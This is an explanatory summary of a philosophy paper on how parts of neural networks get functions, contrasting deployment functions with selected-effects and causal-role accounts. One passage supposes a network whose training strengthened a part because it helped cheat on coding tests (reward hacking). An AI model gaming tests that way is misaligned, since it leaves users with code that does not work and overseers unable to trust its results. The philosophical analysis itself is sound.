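Play-Doh's manufacturer knew why it was adding colors, but engineers can train a neural network without knowing what most of its parts do. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, the philosopher C. Hurshman concluded in 2024 that these parts have no functions derived from anyone's intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

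The conference paper disagrees, and gives the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. It lasts because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about this, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea, so the paper argues that forming these plates was a function of the minerals. Similarly, an AI system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and each part's function is whatever it does to contribute to that.

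Unlike a causal-role function, a deployment function comes with a standard of failure. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, a part that normally helps it answer them can malfunction. The paper also argues that this notion of function suits researchers who study the insides of AI systems, since they mostly want to explain how well a system does the tasks people use it for now. On this view, WD-40 has the function of lubricating after all. That seems right when we judge whether a can of it has failed a customer, but not when we explain why it has its ingredients.

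In reward hacking, the function a part of a network gets from selected effects differs from the one it gets from deployment. Suppose training strengthened a part because it helped the network cheat on coding tests. The part's function is to help the network cheat if selected effects determine function, but not if deployment does, because the people who use the network want programs that work.

People may use the same AI system for conflicting purposes. A developer might train a chatbot to be honest, and a criminal might use it to deceive people. If any use is enough to give the chatbot a function, deceiving people becomes one of its functions. A part that makes it refuse to lie would work as the developer intended but fail by the criminal's standard, so we would have to specify whose purpose we meant before calling that part defective.
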